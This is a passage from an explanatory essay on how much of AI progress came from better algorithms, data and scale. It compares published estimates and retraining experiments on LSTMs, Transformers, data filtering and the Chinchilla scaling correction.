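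*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models that share the same methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues start from the capability scores that they had calculated from many benchmarks and use a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + s

Here k is the benefit from more compute and s is the quality of a model's software. The calculation has two stages:

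1. They estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family consists of models of different sizes with the same training recipe, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k is 0.168.
2. They use this k to calculate s for the other models and measure how fast it rises among the most capable ones, leaving out distilled models. It rises by 0.297 a year, which is worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times the compute.

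The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1, which has a lower k, gives 20-fold. A lower k means that compute brings less benefit, so better software has to account for more of the observed improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the figure for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. None of the three estimates is precise, because each family has only four models.

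They also estimated k from all models at once, which gave a higher k of 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7 times a year. They regard this estimate as biased. Newer models have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted through all of them overstates the effect of compute by including some of the benefit of the software.

Ho's 2026 essay lists these results alongside others. One, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, also comes from a statistical model. For another, Aaron Scher measured how fast the compute needed for given levels of capability fell. The table also includes Erdil and Besiroglu's result for images, converted to a yearly gain.

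| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, from the formula | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, from direct comparisons | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, median result | 16 | not given |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
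| Ho, overall judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges for the two overall judgements are 80% intervals, the range for direct comparisons is the spread of individual results, and the other ranges are 95% intervals.

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones include some of the gains from post-training. Ho intends his own figure of 10 to cover both, although there is too little public data to measure progress in post-training properly. The only yearly figure he lists for post-training alone is 3 times, an informal estimate that Anthropic published without explanation.

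Ho thinks a gain of several times a year is likely because different approaches all give estimates in that range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely on published results and estimates of training compute, and a bias in those sources would affect them in similar ways.

He also finds his own figure hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year implies that compute efficiency improved about a million-fold between them, but their designs do not look different enough to explain that. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few methods that work better at larger scale.

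### New methods and old methods at larger scale

The fits cannot settle that question, because scale and methods changed together between 2017 and 2023. Two different histories could have produced the same results. Researchers may have found many improvements that each saved some compute at any scale, or one important improvement in 2017 whose advantage grew as developers trained larger models.

Suppose the gain from such an improvement is proportional to the square root of training compute. If the compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the gain doubles every year. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, so this growing gain would appear in its time term as steady progress with a halving time of 12 months, even if nobody had invented anything since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues argue that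 growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress in this way.

Ho and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing three versions of their formula with different kinds of scaling exponents. In two of these, α and β could change over time, so that newer methods could benefit more from scale. These versions predicted the missing models almost as well as the preferred one, explaining between 88 and 91% of the variation, so the data fit either history about equally well. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to test the same thing with their capability scores, but had too few leading models at very different amounts of compute.

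To tell the two histories apart, researchers need results for old designs trained with large amounts of compute and new designs trained with small amounts. More models of the usual kind would not help much. Developers have little reason to spend millions of dollars training an outdated design, so published collections rarely include one.

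## Experiments that retrain old and new models

Researchers can train old model designs themselves instead of relying on published models. They choose the design, text and compute for each run, so they know what caused a difference in the results. But university groups can't pay for runs as large as GPT-3's, so they train small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

### Replacing one component at a time

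Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from the components of a recent language model. In each experiment, called an ablation, they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, and trained the network again on C4, a public collection of web text. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. They compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

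| Component | Alternative | Modern version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalisation | after attention | before attention | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Type of normalisation | layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |

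Normalisation keeps the network's signals within a steady range, and the activation function determines a neuron's output from the sum of its inputs. None of the six changes halves the compute needed.

If each component worked independently of the others, the gains would multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained a "Retro Transformer" that combined an older activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer. Including the change from an LSTM to the Retro Transformer raises the product to 21.7, but the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer is 7.9.

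Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing networks to cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Likewise, replacing one part of a modern network may do more damage than replacing several together. If so, ablations overstate what each part contributed.

How much the gains overlap is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, and individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. Since 2.7 is not far below 3.55, the newer Transformer components may overlap much less than the fitted curves suggest.

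Some innovations are hard to test this way. Mixtures of experts are difficult to train at such a small size, and perplexity is not a fair measure for comparing tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use other papers to estimate these gains: at most a factor of 2 from mixtures of experts, about 1.6 from tokenisers and about 3 from better datasets. Even with these included, the combined gain for small models is less than a factor of 100, compared with Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000.

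### The LSTM and the Transformer at different scales

To explain the missing factor of more than 200, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, using 40 tokens of text per parameter. The LSTM had a single layer and used settings from a 2017 study that had tuned such networks carefully. Their one important change was to remove dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Dropout did more harm than good when web text was plentiful, and removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

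The LSTM's compute disadvantage grew as the target loss fell. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

The modern and Retro Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and the gap between the optimisers SGD and Adam (AdamW's close relative) also stayed roughly constant. Of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested at several sizes, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer had a benefit that clearly depended on scale.

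### Why the gain grows with compute

Small differences between two scaling laws are enough to produce this pattern. Let the loss of the old design be a·C^(−α) and that of the new design b·C^(−β), where C is training compute. (Gundlach and colleagues first subtract 1.9, their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.) The gain follows in four steps:

1. An old model trained with compute C has a loss of a·C^(−α).
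2. The new design reaches the same loss with some other amount of compute, C′, for which b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α).
3. Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).
4. The gain is C/C′, or (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α is 0.075 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 0.25, so 10,000 times as much compute raises the gain tenfold.

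In this formula, C is the compute of the old model. For the history of AI, the more natural question is how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer that someone actually trained. If C stands for the Transformer's compute, the gain becomes (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1). With the same α and β, the exponent is one third, and 10,000 times as much compute raises the gain 22-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 match this version. Comparing their figures with other estimates requires checking which model's compute the other researchers hold fixed, because the two versions give increasingly different gains as models grow.

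The gain from switching from the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's rule also depends on scale, but for a different reason. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training models, by assuming that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct and working out the loss of a developer who follows the older rule. As compute grows, the results of the two rules first converge, within the range where researchers had tested the older one, and then diverge. The gain stays below a factor of 10 for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP, but it is still larger than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 1.25 to 1.6.

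### From small runs to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. In the latest revision of their paper, the total gain over an LSTM at that scale is about 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent innovations, the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of nearly 1,300. The remaining factor of about 2.65 matches the gain of 1.33 from newer Transformer components multiplied by 2 for mixtures of experts.

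By this estimate, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a typical notable model of 2023, roughly twice the compute used to train GPT-4.

The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. That figure appears in older discussions and in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 3 times the first version's total and about 6.5 times the revised one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the unexplained gap could come from better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations that they did not test.

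Both totals are close to 22,000, but this is weak evidence. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range from 485 to 35,860, so their experiments could account for all of Ho and colleagues' figure or only a small part of it. That figure is itself an extrapolation.

More importantly, the gain from the same innovations depended on scale. It was less than 100-fold for very small models and several thousand-fold for a typical notable model of 2023. This supports Gundlach and colleagues' argument that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress.

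### Growth that depends on the comparison

The formula also accounts for a result from Gundlach and colleagues. In their series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, although only the training compute rises. They assume that leading models' compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. If the gain grows with the cube root of compute, as in the calculation above, it rises by 4.2^(1/3), or 61% a year.

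The same series shows no growth against a dense Transformer because both kinds of Transformer are assumed to have the same exponent. It grows at a rate that changes with scale when the reference is a Transformer that follows the older rule for model size and data.

The growth rate of 63% a year therefore holds when the comparison is with LSTMs, but it doesn't show that developers are improving on the designs they already use. LSTMs are a reasonable baseline for measuring how much language-model methods improved between 2012 and 2023, but researchers' contribution after 2017 should be measured against an early Transformer, and in these experiments that gain is much smaller.

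This dependence on the reference does not require the total of 3,360 to be accurate. It follows whenever two designs have different exponents.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP per run, so estimating the total for 2023 means extending the curves by about four orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, the gain rises 10-fold if it grows with the fourth root of compute, 22-fold with the cube root and 100-fold with the square root. Researchers would need very precise measurements of α and β to tell these cases apart. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times the compute of the typical model that Gundlach and colleagues chose for 2023, so it lies even further beyond the experiments.

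The exponents also depend on how well each design was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues searched equally hard for good learning rates for the LSTM and the Transformer, but researchers had spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have published little on scaling up LSTMs. The team kept the LSTM at one layer at every size and left out variants invented after 2018. If there is a better way to scale up LSTMs, the real gap is smaller.

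Results with SGD, the optimiser in the ablations, can depend heavily on tuning. Researchers long considered SGD inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used settings recommended by that study and still measured a gap of 1.67. They also found it nearly impossible to enlarge a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

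The Transformer's curve has better support. Its exponent was 0.094, within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that another group had found with the same tokeniser and slightly different text. Chinchilla's developers found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and different data, so exponents from different studies are not interchangeable.

The experiments may also understate the role of scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, cites two papers in which the gain from mixtures of experts keeps growing with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a gain of 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP. These estimates disagree considerably, since the higher one is for the smaller run, but both are well above the constant gain of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

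Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 11,800, and almost all of that total would come from scale-dependent innovations. Growth measured against a dense Transformer would no longer be zero, because the gain from mixtures of experts would rise each year with compute. The example's numbers would change, but its point about the choice of reference would still hold.

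Some useful inventions hardly appear in these figures because they don't save FLOP. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules make training more stable. FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that moves less data in and out of a chip's slower memory, saves time but performs about the same number of operations. Methods for dividing a network among thousands of chips make large runs possible, and a developer without them might be unable to train GPT-4 at all.

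### A second test with small GPT-2 models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly with large amounts of compute. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the steps the unmodified model needed to reach a certain loss by the steps needed with the method. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

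| Method | Expected to depend on compute | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | no | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | no | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | no | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | no | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, and sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the others. Both made the smaller model less efficient to train and had little effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification.

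The combined gain from layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, although these methods are supposed to help about equally at different scales. The published table is also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model, and multi-query attention also ended with a slightly lower loss. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, both gains should be at least 1, but the table gives 0.96 and 0.93.

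Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is only about a twelfth of what the full-size program needs to finish training. Sanderson and colleagues also left out the two innovations for which scale matters most in this argument, since they did not compare a Transformer with an LSTM or train a mixture of experts.

For those innovations, they rely on published results, which put the gain at 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding each have an estimated gain of a factor of about 1.7. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, concludes that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the published estimates put their share at 86 to 89%.

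That share is almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but it does little to confirm their result, because the Transformer dominates both calculations. Sanderson and colleagues' estimates also come from different tasks and amounts of compute, and some are very rough. The 1.7 for rotary encoding, for example, comes from comparing a 110-million-parameter model with a 65-million-parameter model that trained for the same number of steps and performed about as well. Multiplying such estimates also assumes that the gains do not overlap. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments therefore add some evidence that individual methods behave differently at different sizes, but little evidence about how much of the decade's progress depended on scale.

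### Better text or better methods

Gundlach et al. and Sanderson et al. trained old and new designs on the same text, so their experiments cannot show how much progress came from better data. In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data had contributed far more than most new methods over roughly the previous three years. His main example was the Chinese model Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credited almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which included much synthetic text on mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

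Qwen3 and Llama 2 also differ in compute and post-training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. To isolate it, Millidge suggested training an architecture and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, each on text from both years, with the same compute throughout. He expected the text to make most of the difference.

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment a year later. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, and ended with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that its creators filtered with a trained classifier.

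The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, including all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP.
2. For each combination and amount of compute, they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text.
3. They tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
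4. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match the score of the 2019 version.

The experiments used benchmarks because loss would not be a fair measure. A model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of test text could decide which training collection looked better. All runs used the same tokeniser and maximum text length, so neither affected the comparison.

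| What changed | Gain per year (range) | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |

Changing the text therefore brought a gain about three times as large as changing the recipe. Patel and Han consider the two effects mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Each combination was trained only once.

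The compute gains overlap more than this suggests. If they were independent, the combined gain would be 44-fold, but changing both the data and the recipe brought a gain of only about 15-fold. How much credit each gets therefore depends on which changes first. Changing the data first brings a 12-fold gain, and the recipe then adds a factor of only 1.25. Changing the recipe first brings a 3.7-fold gain, and the data then adds a factor of about 4. Data contributes more in both orders, but only narrowly in the second. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives data about 72% of the credit.

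### What the small models leave out

A joint gain of 15-fold in six years is far below the 729-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain each year. Patel and Han suggest that some improvements help only in larger models or with longer texts than those they tested. They also kept the tokeniser fixed, and their compute figures leave out improvements that make finished models cheaper to run.

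Their result for model recipes is similar to the results of the other experiments on small Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer components made models 1.33 to 2.7 times as efficient in combination, and Sanderson and colleagues found a gain of 1.8 to 3.5 times from a different set. These experiments cover different years and use different tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But none suggests that changes to the Transformer made small models even five times as efficient.

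Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Much of it made it possible to use more compute. As networks grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and runs can become too slow to finish. An improvement that prevents these problems may save almost no compute when training a small model, but allow a developer to train one a thousand times larger.

The individual results are also noisy. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did better than the GPT-2 recipe in smaller runs but worse at 10^19 FLOP. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that its specialised texts do not help much with general English multiple-choice questions. Both figures required extrapolation. Patel and Han did only limited tuning of learning rates, and they think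 the true uncertainty for the recipes is larger than their published ranges.

The choice of benchmarks may favour newer collections for another reason. UltraFineWeb uses a filter trained to select text that improves a model's performance, so it should do best on tests of performance. Millidge compares recent models across the industry to pupils intensively coached for an exam. On this view, better scores reflect both useful learning and a closer match between the training data and the test. The collections could rank quite differently on programming or mathematics benchmarks.

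### Whether filtering helps large models

Patel and Han expect the kind of data improvement they studied to matter less for larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful patterns. A large model has capacity to spare, and it needs so much text that strict filtering can leave too little.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that a standard filter improved models trained on pairs of images and text when compute was low. The filter kept about 10% of the pairs. After 450 million iterations, training on all the pairs worked better. By then, a model trained only on the selected pairs had seen each one about 32 times, and the repetitions had become less useful. The unselected pairs were less useful at first but lost less of their value because the model saw them less often.

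Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the same idea on language models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept half of the sample and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes for many passes over each version to find the lowest loss they could reach on it, regardless of how much compute that took.

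The model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, and larger models reached that point in fewer training steps.

They also added deliberately poor text. Documents with their words in random order hurt the smallest model, but a model of 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except in the version where they amounted to eight times the original sample. Mohri and colleagues expect that version to catch up too with more training. Their explanation is that a shuffled document still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from this without confusing shuffled text with normal text.

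The larger the collection, the more compute a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered text to do better than it did with the RefinedWeb filter. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run and nearly 50,000 times GPT-4's. This projection is very uncertain because the samples were less than a ten-thousandth the size of the full crawl.

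Filtering a large web crawl probably still helped at the compute levels of the decade up to GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, well above Patel and Han's range. Most of the common web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, though one team claimed a tenfold gain for its new collection. Those figures come from other collections and tests, so we can't use them to tell how Patel and Han's 12-fold gain changes with scale.

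As models grow, better filtering may become less valuable, while having more text becomes more valuable. By Chinchilla's proportions, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was large enough for Patel and Han's models. A much larger run would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, while newer collections could still supply fresh text. Patel and Han's experiment mainly measures the benefit of selecting better text, and at GPT-4's scale the benefit of having enough text could be just as important.

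## Where the main ideas came from and how long they took

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but inventing the Transformer may not have required much compute. The dates of the decade's main ideas help to show what held researchers back. If an idea worked on a small scale long before anyone used it widely, researchers lacked something else, such as computers or data, but if it appeared years after computers were fast enough to test it, they lacked the idea.

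| Idea | First working example | Large-scale use | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 1980 | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 9 years, then 23 |
| Attention, 2014 | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 years, then 3 |
| Scaling law, January 2020 | Chinchilla's correction, March 2022 | Chinchilla itself | 2 years, then none |

The dates are partly a matter of choice. For example, attention already worked as an addition to recurrent networks in 2014, but the table lists the Transformer as the first network to rely on attention instead of recurrence.

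### Convolutional networks before AlexNet

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, traces them to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of cat vision in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Helping robots see the big picture*. Finn and Anari (2020), in *Lecture 18*, date the first convolutional network, Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, to 1980 and backpropagation for multilayer networks to 1974, though backpropagation became popular only in 1986. In 1989, LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits.

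AlexNet works on the same principle as LeCun's network but is far larger. LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 small images in three days on a workstation. It needed about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per image and processed about 168,000 images, counting repeats, so its training took roughly 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. AlexNet's training took about seven million times as much computation. It would have taken 60,000 years at the workstation's speed, and six years on a computer 10,000 times as fast.

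Slow computers explain most of the 23-year delay, but probably not the last few years of it. Hardware as fast as AlexNet's cost about $6,400 in 2012. If chips had improved at the rate that Cottier and colleagues assume for later years, it would have cost about $32,000 in 2007, which many university laboratories could have afforded.

In 2007, AlexNet would have had no suitable photographs to train on. Fei-Fei Li conceived ImageNet in 2006, according to VentureBeat, and the ImageNet contest began in 2010. Few researchers were interested in neural networks, either. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls that the field ignored and mocked them, and that he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019), he writes that progress also depended on software tools.

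Adoption was quick after AlexNet won. All three of its developers were working for Google within six months, according to HITB's *Google’s AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*.

### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader to see how much 33 years of better methods would improve it. The original images no longer existed, so he made similar ones from a later collection, and had to guess some details of the design. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and got 82 of 2,007 test images wrong, compared with 102 for the original.

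He then added newer methods one after another, keeping the network the same size. He also tried about seven times as many training images.

| Version | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| Also with the AdamW optimiser | 72 | 3.59% |
| Also with randomly shifted images | 43 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and a newer activation function | 32 | 1.59% |
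| 1989 design, 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
| All changes, 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.25% |

With the original number of images, newer methods cut the errors by 61%. They needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Extra images alone cut the errors by 34%. With the newer methods already in place, extra images removed only eight more errors, which could be partly due to chance.

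The largest single improvement came from shifting each image by up to one pixel during training, which gave the network more varied examples. That training run would have taken about eight days on LeCun's workstation, so he could have tried it at the time.

After these changes, Karpathy ran out of methods that helped, and a miniature Transformer did worse. Many other modern inventions, such as residual connections, mainly help to train much larger networks. He concluded that a researcher sent back to 1989 with today's knowledge would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress. Reading digits is an easy task, and the original network already got 95% right, so the rerun can't show how much the newer methods would help with harder tasks. Its result fits the retraining experiments, in which small language models gained relatively little from newer components.

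### From attention to GPT-4

From 2014 to 2017, researchers mostly used attention alongside recurrence in translation networks, until the Transformer's inventors removed the recurrent part.

Inventing the Transformer did not take an unusual amount of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the training runs in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. Seq2Seq, the LSTM translation system of 2014, had used about as much for a single model. Unpublished failed experiments may have raised the Transformer's total compute several times over, but a well-equipped laboratory could probably have built it in 2014 or 2015 if someone had thought of it.

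Using the Transformer on a large scale took much more compute than developing it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which implies about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 8,000 times the compute for all the experiments in the Transformer paper, and GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

Developers in 2017 also lacked the techniques that OpenAI reportedly used to spread GPT-4 over many chips. Barnett dates the first, which puts different groups of layers on different chips, to November 2018, and the second, which splits the arithmetic within each layer across chips, to September 2019. The team that developed the second technique used hardware about 750 times as fast as the Transformer team's machine.

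Researchers also learned from large runs which ideas deserved their attention. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that the Transformer became the standard design only as it was shown to work at higher and higher levels of compute. Josephson gives multi-query attention as another example. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where saving memory hardly mattered, and developers of larger models such as Google's PaLM later adopted it.

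### Why the Chinchilla correction took two years

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on relatively little text and to stop well before the loss levelled off. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Chinchilla's developers later recommended increasing each by a factor of about 3.2.

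The original rule quickly influenced practice. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later, and other developers followed its example. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the largest models grew from 175 to 530 billion parameters while their training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's developers recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7. By their rule, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens.

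In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives two reasons for the delay: the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. The first reason is plausible. Ho and colleagues estimate that the better rule would have reduced even PaLM's compute by a factor of only 1.6, and models kept improving as they grew, so developers had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

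The second reason concerns how Chinchilla's developers found the mistake. They trained over 400 models, using about 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, a third of GPT-3's training compute. But they could have found it with much less compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by repeating the analysis with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They measured the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows in proportion to C^*a*, where C is training compute. An exponent of 0.5 means model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion.

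| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's operations | 0.71 |
| Also with a shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also with optimiser settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the operations in the network's last layer, which can make up most of the computation in a very small model. They had also used the same warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, for every model. It was so long that small models needed extra text to get past it. For small models, they had also processed too many tokens between weight updates. These three choices made small models seem to need more text than they did, or to use less compute than they did, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the problem with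 the updates, and correcting for it lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

Chinchilla's developers had blamed a different choice, the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this schedule reduced the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan and colleagues' and excluded the same kind of parameters from their counts. They got an exponent close to 0.73.

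The corrected experiment took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, plus 2 × 10^20 for tuning, or roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI could easily have run it in 2020, so the delay had more to do with the lack of a careful check than with a shortage of compute. But Porian and colleagues already knew the answer they were trying to explain, and nobody in 2020 knew which details to suspect.

### How much compute the discoveries took

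Barnett made similar estimates for 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Barnett also found that about half of the 36 used less compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Fewer would meet both limits. A memory-saving technique called ZeRO, for example, took almost no compute in total but needed hardware several times as fast as eight H100s.

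The innovations that predate GPT-4 took much less compute than the later ones. Of the 22 that Barnett dates before its release, 19 took less than 10^22 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, compared with only 5 of the 14 later ones. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, he finds that compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute for the largest training runs grew faster, so the typical innovation took a shrinking fraction of a leading model's compute.

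These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, the earlier work behind each innovation, post-training, and unpublished methods from closed laboratories, so the research took more compute than they show, perhaps much more. But researchers with less compute might have found ways to make the same discoveries with less. Barnett's limit would exclude Chinchilla's scaling law, among other innovations, but Porian and colleagues' experiment would have fitted within it.

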